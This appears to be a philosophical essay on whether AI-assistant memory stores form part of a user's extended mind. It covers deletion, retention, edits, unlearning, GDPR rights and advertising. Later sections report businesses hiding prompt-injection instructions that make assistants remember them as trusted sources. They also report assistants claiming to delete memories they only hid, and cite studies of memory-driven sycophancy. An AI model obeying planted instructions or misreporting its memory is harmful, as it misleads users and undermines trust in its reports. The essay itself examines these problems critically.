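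Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes a different addition to Clark's later list, which requires that a resource be reliably available, trusted and easy to access. Under the maintainability criterion, the person must also keep evaluating whether the resource meets those conditions, and must be able to expel it if it doesn't. Oliveira wants AI systems to have an off switch before anyone couples with them, and advises people to put off doing so until they understand the systems better.

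If Ruth had to evaluate her notes constantly, as the criterion literally requires, she couldn't trust them automatically, as Otto trusts his. It makes more sense to require that she be able to reassess them when she has a reason to. A provider-run store can meet that requirement if she can inspect the entries, switch them off and delete them. But the criterion protects only her power to end the arrangement and doesn't prevent the provider from ending it first.

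Maintainability is also a standard that the brain doesn't meet. Inga can't delete a memory she has come to distrust, although she can try to ignore it. The criterion is useful for choosing an assistant, but it is doubtful that something must meet it to be part of a mind.

### How memories disappear

A provider can close Ruth's account. OpenAI's terms of use that took effect in December 2024 allow this if she breaks the rules, if the law requires it, or if her use could cause risk or harm. OpenAI may also close an unpaid account after a year without use, with advance notice. If it discontinues a service, it promises notice and a refund for any prepaid time left. The notice is more useful to Ruth, because the refund doesn't compensate her for losing a year of records, and notice gives her time to export them.

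Users can also lose their stored data when a product is discontinued. Humane, an American start-up, sold a wearable assistant called the AI Pin. In February 2025 it announced that it was selling much of its business to HP, and that in ten days it would disconnect the devices from its servers and delete the owners' data. Someone who relied on the device as Otto relies on his notebook would have had only those ten days to find a replacement.

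Storage limits cause less dramatic losses. ChatGPT's original list of saved memories had a fixed capacity, so a user who filled it had to delete old entries before ChatGPT could save new ones. In the forum thread *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything*, one paying user reports clearing more than 100 entries to reorganise them, then finding that ChatGPT had confirmed new saves without storing anything. The account is unverified, and the user says that ChatGPT wrote the summary of what happened. But the danger it describes is serious, because Ruth would have had only the assistant's confirmation as evidence that a new entry existed.

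A fault can also remove many people's memories at once. In November 2025, OpenAI said it was investigating missing ChatGPT memories. *Issues with ChatGPT Memory* (2025), from the outage-monitoring service IsDown, dates the start of the incident to 6 November and classes it as minor. OpenAI later said it had recovered memories for some of those affected, but warned that people who had created new memories during the incident might still find gaps. It said it was still working to restore memories from before the incident.

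In TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users*, one user says that their whole list of memories went blank just after ChatGPT had saved a recipe. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* suggests logging out and in again, which has worked for some people. In those cases the entries still existed and the user had only lost access to them, as Inga might fail to recall a name and then remember it an hour later. If the entries were gone, users had to retype them one at a time, and only those who had kept a copy would have known what to type.

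Sometimes the system never forms the memory. During one fault, OpenAI warned that parts of some conversations might not be saved. Pingoru's *Elevated ChatGPT conversation errors affecting Plus, Pro, Business, and Edu users* (2026) dates the fault to 4 August. If Ruth had explained that afternoon why she rejected the supplier, she might have searched for the explanation in September and found nothing.

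These incidents show that users can lose memories, but there seem to be no independent figures on how often this happens or how many memories are lost permanently. For most users, the memory probably still meets the condition on access despite a rare fault. A user whose list was empty for weeks would have a much weaker case that it was part of their mind during that period.

### Deletion as an injury

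If the narrower version of the claim is true, some of Ruth's standing beliefs are in the file, and erasing it can end them. Deleting the walnut entry wouldn't end her belief that she is allergic, because she also remembers the allergy herself. But if the notes on the supplier are the only record of why she rejected him, deleting them would make her stop believing that he delivers late. She wouldn't feel anything when this happened, and she might order from him again.

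Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, argue that damage of this general kind could be a personal assault. Their argument has two premises:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. External artifacts can partly make up a person's mental faculties, if she has integrated them into her cognitive system in the right way.

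Intentionally compromising such an artifact is therefore plausibly an assault on the person. The first premise is based on a British legal precedent under which bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". The second comes from the theory of extended cognition and is assumed rather than proved.

Carter and Palermos describe a hacker who disables two people's laptops with the same malware. One laptop is new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit how he thinks and works. They conclude that only the second owner has suffered an assault, because only his laptop was part of his cognitive machinery.

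An obvious reply is that he can buy another laptop and restore his files. Carter and Palermos answer that this reasoning has a disturbing implication. Once bionic limbs worked as well as real ones, deliberately destroying someone's arm would count only as property damage. They concede that an online backup may remove the worry about today's hardware, but say the worry then applies to the backup. If people's cloud accounts are part of who they are, an attack on the accounts is an attack on them, and companies such as Google and Apple may owe their users much more than the companies have assumed.

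The argument covers less of Ruth's assistant than this suggests. For Carter and Palermos, an artifact is integrated only if it and the person continually affect each other through feedback loops. They exclude phone numbers stored on a SIM card and shopping lists, because information flows only one way when the person looks it up. By that standard, the notes on the supplier are outside Ruth's mind. Her work with the assistant on six drafts of a letter might qualify, but the base model does much of the processing in that work. Their account therefore favours extended processes, while the best case for leaving out the base model concerns standing beliefs.

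They also define assault as intentional and without consent. The November fault was presumably an accident, so it wouldn't count. Humane's deletion wouldn't count either, unless the company meant to harm its customers. Closing Ruth's account is intentional, but she accepted terms that allow it. A defender could reply that accepting general terms isn't consent to a particular injury, just as a patient who signs a hospital's admission form hasn't agreed to every operation.

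In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, Chatterjee reaches a similar conclusion but doesn't limit it to assault. She argues that unlawful damage to objects that extend the mind should count as a violation of the body, like battery or false imprisonment, and not just of property.

The main reply is that the law can protect Ruth's records strongly without deciding where her mind ends. Carter and Palermos mention people with dementia or brain damage who depend on their phones to remember things. If someone wiped such a phone, its owner might be unable to find her way home or recognise a visitor, and that is reason enough for a severe penalty. Similarly, stealing a wheelchair can be much worse than stealing a bicycle, even if the wheelchair isn't part of its owner's body.

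Deleting something that is part of the user's mind isn't necessarily a serious loss either. If Ruth's preference for grams were one of her extended states and the provider deleted it, she could restore it with a few seconds of typing. People also forget trivial things all the time without serious harm. How bad a deletion is seems to depend on what the user can no longer do, how hard it is to repair and whether she agreed to it.

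In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) argues against Carter and Palermos that "extended assault" either is just a new name that follows from the extended mind theory or rests on the mistaken idea that the ethical right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. He also argues that the theory isn't a reliable basis for legal protections.

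Carter and Palermos cite *Riley v. California* (2014) in support of their view, but the case fits this reply better. The US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Chief Justice Roberts joked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But the Court protected the phone because of how much private information it holds, and didn't have to treat it as part of anyone's mind.

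Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, examine two moral arguments for preferring the extended view to the view that tools only support a mind inside the body, and find that neither succeeds. *Why There Are Still Moral Reasons to Prefer Extended over Embedded* defends the moral case against an earlier critique. Even if that defence works, it would give people a reason to talk about minds as extended, but it wouldn't be evidence that Ruth's notes are part of her mind.

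### When the user deletes and the provider keeps

The provider may still have a record that Ruth wants to delete, which can happen simply because the same information is stored in several places. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't delete the saved memories that came from it, and deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the chat. If Ruth removed "doubts her career choices" from her profile but kept the conversations it came from, the software could draw the same conclusion again.

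Providers also keep deleted material for a time. OpenAI usually removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed it to train models on those chats, and for 30 days otherwise. It said it wouldn't use deleted chats for future training.

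Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. Ruth can require a company to delete her personal data without undue delay if, for example, the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose, or if it relied on her consent and she has withdrawn it. The right covers inferences as well as what she typed, so she can ask the company to delete the line about her career even though she probably can't demand it in portable form. The exceptions include data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law.

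A court can stop a provider from deleting many users' data at once. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the news organisations in the case feared losing evidence of infringement. The order covered free and most paid accounts, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

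The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and the magistrate judge approved this in October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to preserve chats deleted after 26 September, except those from certain accounts the news organisations had identified. But it had to keep what it had already preserved. Someone who deleted a chat about a divorce in June 2025 might reasonably have believed it was gone by July, but OpenAI was still storing it for a lawsuit that had nothing to do with her.

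The stored copy wouldn't be part of her mind, even if the chat had once held some of her beliefs. Keeping it may have violated her privacy, but it was only a record of what she used to think, because she could no longer consult it and ChatGPT no longer used it to answer her. For the same reason, a copy kept by the provider doesn't defeat Oliveira's criterion, as long as she can stop it from affecting her thinking. She would lose that power if the software went on using deleted entries to shape its advice.

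### Files, adapters and base weights

Deletion is easiest to define for memory stored in a file. The provider removes the sentence about the supplier and every copy of it, including backups, so the software can no longer put it in the model's input. The provider can check by searching its systems for the sentence, but a profile or another chat may contain the same information in different words.

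The provider can delete a whole adapter just as easily. The base model's matrix W was frozen during training, so when the provider removes A and B, the output goes back from Wx + BAx to exactly Wx. Nothing learned from Ruth's emails remains in that model. But Ruth can't delete only what the adapter learned about the supplier's late deliveries. The provider would have to train a new adapter without the emails that mention him. If the provider had merged the adapter into W and kept neither the original matrix nor the adapter, it couldn't easily remove even the whole adapter.

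Removing Ruth's conversations from the base weights is much harder. Unless she has opted out, OpenAI could train its next model on some of those conversations. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on small batches of text. Each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous ones produced, so Ruth's chats affect later adjustments for strangers' texts.

The provider can't just subtract Ruth's contribution, because her text changes the effect of later training steps. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each piece of text moves it halfway towards a target. Ruth's text has a target of 4, so it moves the weight to 2. A stranger's text, which comes next, has a target of 2, so the weight stays at 2. If the provider now subtracts the 2 that Ruth's text added, it gets 0. But without Ruth's text, the stranger's would have moved the weight from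 0 to 1. The provider can find this correct value only by repeating the later step. That takes far more computation in a real model, which has billions of weights and an enormous number of training steps.

The sure way to remove a user's data from a trained model is to train the whole model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, usually adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material. It is hard to prove that these methods remove the information rather than just make it harder to extract. A provider can also filter the model's answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. When Anthropic introduced its 2025 terms, it acknowledged that a user who later withdraws permission can't remove her data from models it has already trained.

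Whether Article 17 applies to the weights themselves depends partly on whether personal data can be extracted from them. Most conversations probably have only a tiny, diffuse effect on the weights, but language models can memorise some passages and repeat them word for word. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge each case by how likely someone is to be able to extract the data. If a company processed the data unlawfully, they may order it to erase a dataset or even a model.

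Training on users' conversations complicates the division between the personal and shared parts of an assistant. The provider can delete every item that exists only for Ruth and still have a base model that her conversations helped to shape and that millions of strangers use.

Training on Ruth's conversations also creates a possible exception to the argument for leaving out the base model. Suppose the model had memorised her sentence about the supplier's late deliveries and could repeat it with her saved memories switched off. The weights would hold a definite statement that she wrote and once endorsed. It still wouldn't be a good candidate for one of her beliefs, because she wouldn't know it was there and couldn't count on getting it. But if she found that a certain question always brought it up, and came to depend on the answer, its presence in the shared weights would no longer be a reason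 to exclude it.

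## When the provider or an outsider edits the memory

In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe an intruder who opens Otto's notebook while he is asleep and changes "53rd Street" to "43rd Street". In the morning Otto looks up the museum and walks to the wrong street. He trusts his notebook as much as before, but he is now acting on an address that someone else changed.

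Tearing out the page would have done less damage, because Otto would have found no address and asked somebody. People usually notice a missing entry when they look for it, but an altered entry looks like all the others, and Otto has no memory of the original to compare it with. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind partly because he accepts its contents without checking, and the intruder's edit works for the same reason. The more fully a resource meets their trust condition, the more a silent edit can change what its user does.

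Editing is a harder problem than deletion for the claim about Ruth. If the provider deletes her notes on the supplier, she has fewer extended beliefs, but if it rewrites the notes, it is unclear whether she now has beliefs she never formed or is only following someone else's note.

The provider can also edit a user's memory far more easily than an intruder can. Its software routinely rewrites entries, and one update can change how it does this for millions of people. Most of these changes are harmless, and some are improvements.

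### Kinds of edit

Edits to Ruth's record differ in what they do to the content, and in whether she can see them, agree to them and undo them:

| Kind of edit | Example | Can Ruth see it? | Has she agreed? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage change that keeps the meaning | The provider moves the walnut entry to a new database | No | Only through the general terms | She has no reason to |
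| Compression or re-ranking | Three chats about the supplier become one line, or the line drops out of the search results | Sometimes the new line, rarely the ranking | Only by leaving memory on | Partly, if the original chats remain |
| Correction of an error | "Deadline in August" becomes "deadline in September" | Usually, if she can open the entry | Yes, if she reported the change | Yes, by editing the entry |
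| Change that serves someone else's aim | A new line tells the assistant to prefer one firm's products | Only if the line appears where she looks | No | Yes, once she has found it |

A change in how the memory file is stored doesn't undermine the claim that it could be part of the user's mind. The molecules in Inga's brain change all the time while she goes on believing that the museum is on 53rd Street, so it would be odd to require the file to stay physically the same.

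Compression is riskier because the software has to select what to leave out. "Rejected the supplier in March after three late deliveries; his prices were fine" might become "rejected the supplier in March over deliveries and prices". Small losses can also add up. If the software revises its own previous version every week, and each revision has a 98 per cent chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has a 0.98⁵², or about 35 per cent, chance of surviving a year. Software that works from the original chats each time doesn't accumulate errors in this way.

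A complete ban on editing would be a mistake because it would also rule out corrections. Clowes and colleagues adapt an example of Clark's, in which someone relies on a display that supplies facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds a fault that produces wrong answers and repairs it. On the extended view, it has changed what the user believes without asking her, but she expects such repairs and would have more reason to complain if the manufacturer left the fault alone. Old entries can also do harm if nobody updates them. In another of their examples, a man decides to diet, but his assistant keeps showing him takeaway offers because it still relies on a record of his old habits.

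Dreaming, OpenAI's background process, can also introduce an error when it updates an entry. If the user cancelled her July trip to Singapore and never told ChatGPT, changing "You're going" to "You went" replaces an accurate record of her plan with a false claim that she travelled. Her memory summary may not show this false claim.

A useful test of whether an edit is acceptable is whether Ruth would agree to it if she saw the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. She would accept the September deadline at once but refuse a line that a firm had paid to put there. The provider's motive is a poor guide, because a company can profit from a correction that its user also wants.

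### How stored information changes the answers

If a memory entry affects Ruth only through the assistant's advice, editing it matters only if the entry changes that advice. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that stored information changes a model's answers, often for the worse. Many examine sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user when it shouldn't.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 students at American colleges, who used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without information from these conversations, and another model judged whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the user increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for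 Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini.

The profile made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, so the problem may not be inevitable. The user's own information also doesn't explain the whole effect, because Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 per cent more agreeable even after invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

A larger effect appeared when Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared whole conversations with the notes that memory software extracts from them. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, started with 598 existing questions about science, medicine and morality. For each question, they had a model invent a plausible mistake, and then had two models act out a conversation in which a user made that mistake. Finally they put the original question to the model under test. Their measure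 of sycophancy counts only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no earlier conversation to go on:

sycophancy rate = answers that switch to the user's mistake / answers that were correct without any context.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7 per cent when it received the whole conversation, 41.2 per cent when it received notes from a memory system called Mem0, and 18.1 per cent with another system, Zep. With Mem0, the model answered only 55.7 per cent of these questions correctly, while guessing between the two options for each question would give about 50 per cent. On the science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent with Mem0.

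Bensal and colleagues attribute much of this to the software's tendency to keep the user's claim in its notes and discard the assistant's correction. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from about 42 to about 7 per cent. Notes could also improve answers. When the model had first answered a moral question wrongly and the stored opinion was right, the model switched to the right answer in up to 87 per cent of cases.

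The conversations were invented and the memory systems were products for software developers, so the figures don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. They do show that compression can reverse a conversation's conclusion without adding anything false. If Ruth said almonds were unsafe for her and the assistant explained that they were safe, an entry that records only her claim accurately reports what she said but is misleading.

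In one of the remedies, the researchers relabelled the assistant's remarks as the user's so that Mem0 would record them too. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0 to 20.3 per cent, but the notes now often attributed the assistant's corrections to the user. A provider that cared only about the answers might consider this an improvement, although the file would be a worse record of what the user believed. A plain summary that recorded who said what reduced the rate further, to 12.8 per cent, with about the same amount of text.

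*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models use memories where they don't belong. The researchers gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 invented memories, each set followed by a question. In the median model, irrelevant memories spoiled the answer in 53 per cent of the tests designed to detect this. In the tests of sycophancy, the median failure rate was about 98 per cent. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 4 and 59 per cent.

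The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would cause failures, and they counted a test as failed if any one of three answers was bad, so it doesn't follow that memory ruins half of all ordinary answers. A model that gave a bad answer 30 per cent of the time would fail such a test about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). The tests are better evidence that the memories caused the failures, because answers with misplaced information became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers randomly swapped the memories between questions.

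Sycophancy creates a particular problem for someone whose file is supposed to be part of her mind. If Ruth's file lists the supplier as unreliable and the assistant agrees, she may treat its agreement as a second opinion, when it may only be repeating her own opinion from March. Inga doesn't treat her memory of the museum's address as independent confirmation of what she already believes, but Ruth could make that mistake every day because her own belief reaches her as advice from the assistant.

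### Changing the effect without changing the text

The provider can alter an entry's effect without editing its text. It can change the model's instructions for using memories, the rules for retrieving them, or the model itself.

Bensal and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on sycophancy. They gave models the same extracted notes, and the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 31.2 per cent when the prompt presented the notes as memories and 20.0 per cent when it presented them as an earlier conversation. In a separate test, a warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions reduced Mem0's rate from 41.0 to 26.5 per cent.

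Retrieval rules can have an even greater effect. Software often scores each memory by its similarity to the user's question and ignores those that score below a threshold. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 60 per cent, misplaced memories disappeared from the answers, and sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent. But the failure rate on tests in which the models needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. A provider that made this change to reduce flattery would make Ruth's file almost useless without altering its contents.

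Providers could also train a model to treat memories differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a method for training a model of when memory should affect an answer. The method collects people's preferences among replies that use the same stored information in different ways, and trains the model on those preferences. Other people's preferences would then partly determine how Ruth's walnut entry affects replies.

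Ruth's settings page would look the same before and after any of these changes. She can't normally see the instructions or the threshold, nobody asks her to approve the changes, and she can't restore the old versions. These changes resemble a drug that leaves each of Inga's memories as it was but makes her slightly more inclined to act on old ones. As with a move to another model, the danger is greatest for entries that affect Ruth only through the assistant's advice.

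Users already have trouble telling what an entry does. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time. The instruction appeared among her saved memories, but ChatGPT didn't reliably follow it. This is one person's experience with an older version, but it shows that an accurate entry doesn't always change how the model responds.

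Instructions can also determine what an assistant tells people about its own memory. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen reports that xAI's Grok had an instruction never to confirm that it had changed or forgotten a memory. In her team's tests of several products, an assistant sometimes claimed to have removed a memory and admitted only under further questioning that it was just not mentioning it. A reader tried and failed to reproduce this with ChatGPT. A model's account of its own memory is weak evidence either way.

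### Entries that outsiders plant

People outside the company can try to write in the file too. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had found businesses hiding instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with an AI assistant. Clicking the button produced a summary, but it also sent the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the business as a trusted source. Over 60 days of examining links in email, the researchers identified 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. These were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and their fields included health and finance.

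Microsoft counted only attempts, so its report doesn't show how many memories companies have changed, but it is good evidence that they consider assistants' memories worth influencing. Microsoft says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Microsoft also sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject.

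The hidden request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. The audits of ChatGPT's memory identified requested entries by words such as "remember", so they would have classed a planted entry as a requested one. A label that reads "saved at your request" therefore doesn't prove that Ruth endorses the entry. For that, she would have to recognise the sentence as something she meant.

A planted line such as "Acme is the most reliable supplier" doesn't become her belief while it is unread, for the same reason that the unread line about her career doesn't. It may still lead the assistant to recommend Acme. If she accepts the recommendation, she forms an ordinary belief in her own head, based on bad advice.

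If the planted line did count as part of Ruth's mind, it would be harder to say who was responsible. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruiter who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool, most of the blame seems to fall on its developer. If it is part of Janet's cognitive machinery, the biased decision looks like hers. That result would be unfair to someone in Ruth's position. A defender of the extended mind can avoid it by treating responsibility as a separate question, as people do when someone acts on a delusion that another person induced with a drug.

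### Memory and advertising

Ads began appearing in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the software may use memories and past chats to choose ads if the user has turned on both memory and personalised ads. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see anyone's memories, and that ads don't appear beside sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Users can turn personalisation off or stop it from using memories and past chats. At first, OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

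OpenAI's page gives instructions for turning personalisation off. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes an opt-in prompt that appears before personalisation begins. The arrangement may differ between countries, so Ruth would have to check her own settings.

Using a user's memory to select an ad doesn't edit the memory. It is like a shopkeeper reading Otto's notebook and then putting up a poster on Otto's route to the museum. The entry for 53rd Street stays the same, and Otto can ignore the poster. OpenAI says that clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to a user's memory. But if the user asks ChatGPT about an ad, later chats may refer to that conversation, so an advertiser's claims could enter the user's record.

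Even if OpenAI keeps all these promises, advertising gives a provider a second reason to remember things. A note that Ruth is about to redecorate may be of little use to her but valuable to a paint company. Bogen argues that AI companies' need for money will push them to use personal data to influence purchases or keep people on the service. This is a prediction, not evidence that any provider has slanted its memories, but it is a reason to examine what the software records as well as whether an ad changes the next answer.

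If the file is part of Ruth's mind, letting an advertising system read it raises a question of mental privacy too. Palermos argues in *Mind my extended mind* that information in devices that people have integrated into their thinking may qualify as mental data. Clowes and colleagues discuss his proposal that only the person whose mind it is should have access to such information, and object that a company might have to monitor people closely to learn which of their data qualifies. An AI assistant couldn't follow the rule literally, because the provider's software has to read the walnut entry to leave walnuts out of a recipe. It would be more practical to restrict the purposes for which the entry can be read, so that the software could read it to answer Ruth but an advertising system could not.

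### What the altered notebook means for Otto's beliefs

Nobody disputes that Otto believes the museum is on 43rd Street once he has read the altered page. People disagree about what he believes in the hours after the intruder's visit, before he opens the notebook. Clark and Chalmers raised this question and left it open.

If past endorsement is necessary for belief, Otto believes neither address during those hours. He never endorsed "43rd Street", and "53rd Street" is no longer in the notebook. On this view, the intruder has deleted one belief and will deceive Otto into forming another in the morning.

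Clowes and colleagues instead say that the intruder seems to have changed one of Otto's standing beliefs, so that Otto already believes the museum is on 43rd Street while he is still asleep. In their view, his mind remains extended, and the intruder has manipulated it. They cite the philosopher J. Adam Carter's distinction between manipulation that gives someone a new belief and manipulation that removes an old one, and the intruder's edit does both.

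The first description seems better to me for a single altered entry. It explains why the sentence is not Otto's without denying that he will act on it. It also allows harmless edits, since someone who copies "53rd Street" in neater handwriting preserves what he endorsed. But only people who keep the endorsement condition can use this description. A defender who drops that condition to count memories written by software must accept that the intruder can change Otto's beliefs by editing his notebook.

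Either way, the edit wrongs Otto, and consent seems the natural safeguard. Clowes and colleagues quote Vold and Hernández-Orallo, who hold that manufacturers should get informed consent before updating or discontinuing AI systems that extend the mind. The basketball example shows that such a rule can delay useful repairs, and some security updates are too urgent to wait for consent. A product may also stop working if its user refuses an update. Clowes and colleagues add that a company must be able to identify its users to notify them, which could reduce their privacy. This objection is weak in the case of Ruth's assistant, because the provider already has her account and can notify her there.

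The rule is even harder to apply when the extension is a person. Nell Wooden supplied people's names for her husband. If her memory held some of his beliefs, a ban on changing them without his consent would have forbidden her to change her own mind about who somebody was.

A defender can also point out that other people alter ordinary memories. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 32 per cent of the "smashed into" group remembered seeing broken glass, compared with 14 per cent of the "hit" group. The film showed no broken glass. The students' memories were still their own, so a memory can be part of someone's mind even if others can alter it.

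Misleading questions can alter a person's biological memory, so a memory isn't external just because others can edit it. But the two kinds of editing aren't equal. A person has to hear and understand a misleading question before it can affect her memory, and she has some chance to resist it. A provider can replace an exact phrase in her stored memory while she sleeps, do the same to a million other people, and leave no trace that any of them could find.

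How often edits happen also matters. One altered entry doesn't disqualify the rest of Otto's notebook, just as one false memory doesn't disqualify the rest of Inga's. But if software regularly rewrote most of Ruth's entries, she would be relying on the provider's judgement about what to tell her rather than on what she had once accepted.

### Correcting the record

Article 16 of the GDPR, the right to rectification, lets Ruth require a company to correct inaccurate personal data about her without undue delay. She can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own, depending on what the company uses the data for.

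The right works well for factual mistakes. If the file lists price as Ruth's reason for rejecting the supplier, and she can show it was late deliveries, the company should change it. The entry "Doubts her career choices" is harder to challenge, because the provider might call it a fair inference. Ruth could ask to add that she wants to move into training, so that the file at least includes her own account as well as the software's.

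In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose of collecting it. A candidate's wrong answer accurately records what he knew, so he can't use the right to correction to change it afterwards. By the same reasoning, if Ruth misquoted the supplier's price in March, the old chat may be an accurate record of what she typed, but a profile entry that repeated the figure as a fact could still need correcting.

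Rectification works only after she notices the error, and the altered notebook is dangerous because its owner doesn't notice the change. Article 16 doesn't oblige a provider to report every revision to her. It also gives her little control over general instructions about how the model uses memory, because those instructions are the same for everyone and contain no data about her.

A change log would solve part of the problem. It would need to show the old and new wording, the date and the cause of each edit, such as "you told us", "automatic summary" or "text from a web page", so that Ruth could find an edit and reverse it. But she might act on the edit before checking the log, and important edits would be hard to find among hundreds of small ones. The log would also omit a new retrieval rule unless the provider recorded such changes.

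Asking the user to approve an edit first would do more to secure her endorsement. If the assistant showed her "Acme is the most reliable supplier" and asked whether to save it, she would probably notice that she had never said so. Too many requests would lead people to approve them without reading. To avoid this, the provider could ask only about changes in meaning and not about spelling corrections, but the software would then have to tell the two apart. Even then, her approval would cover only the sentence, not everything the model might do with it.

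If Ruth keeps her own copy, she can catch edits that the log omits or records incorrectly. Ordinary software can compare her copy with the provider's file each month and mark every word that differs. The copy can't stop an edit, and it becomes outdated unless she adds legitimate changes to it. If the assistant instead worked from a file that only she could alter, the provider couldn't rewrite her notes, though its model could still misread them.

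To detect a change in instructions, which comparing files would miss, Ruth could reuse some of the 40 questions she wrote to test a move between assistants. If the answer about the supplier changes from "late deliveries" to "price" while the two files still match, the cause is probably the model, its instructions or the retrieval rules. She should ask each question several times, because the same model can give different answers on the same day.
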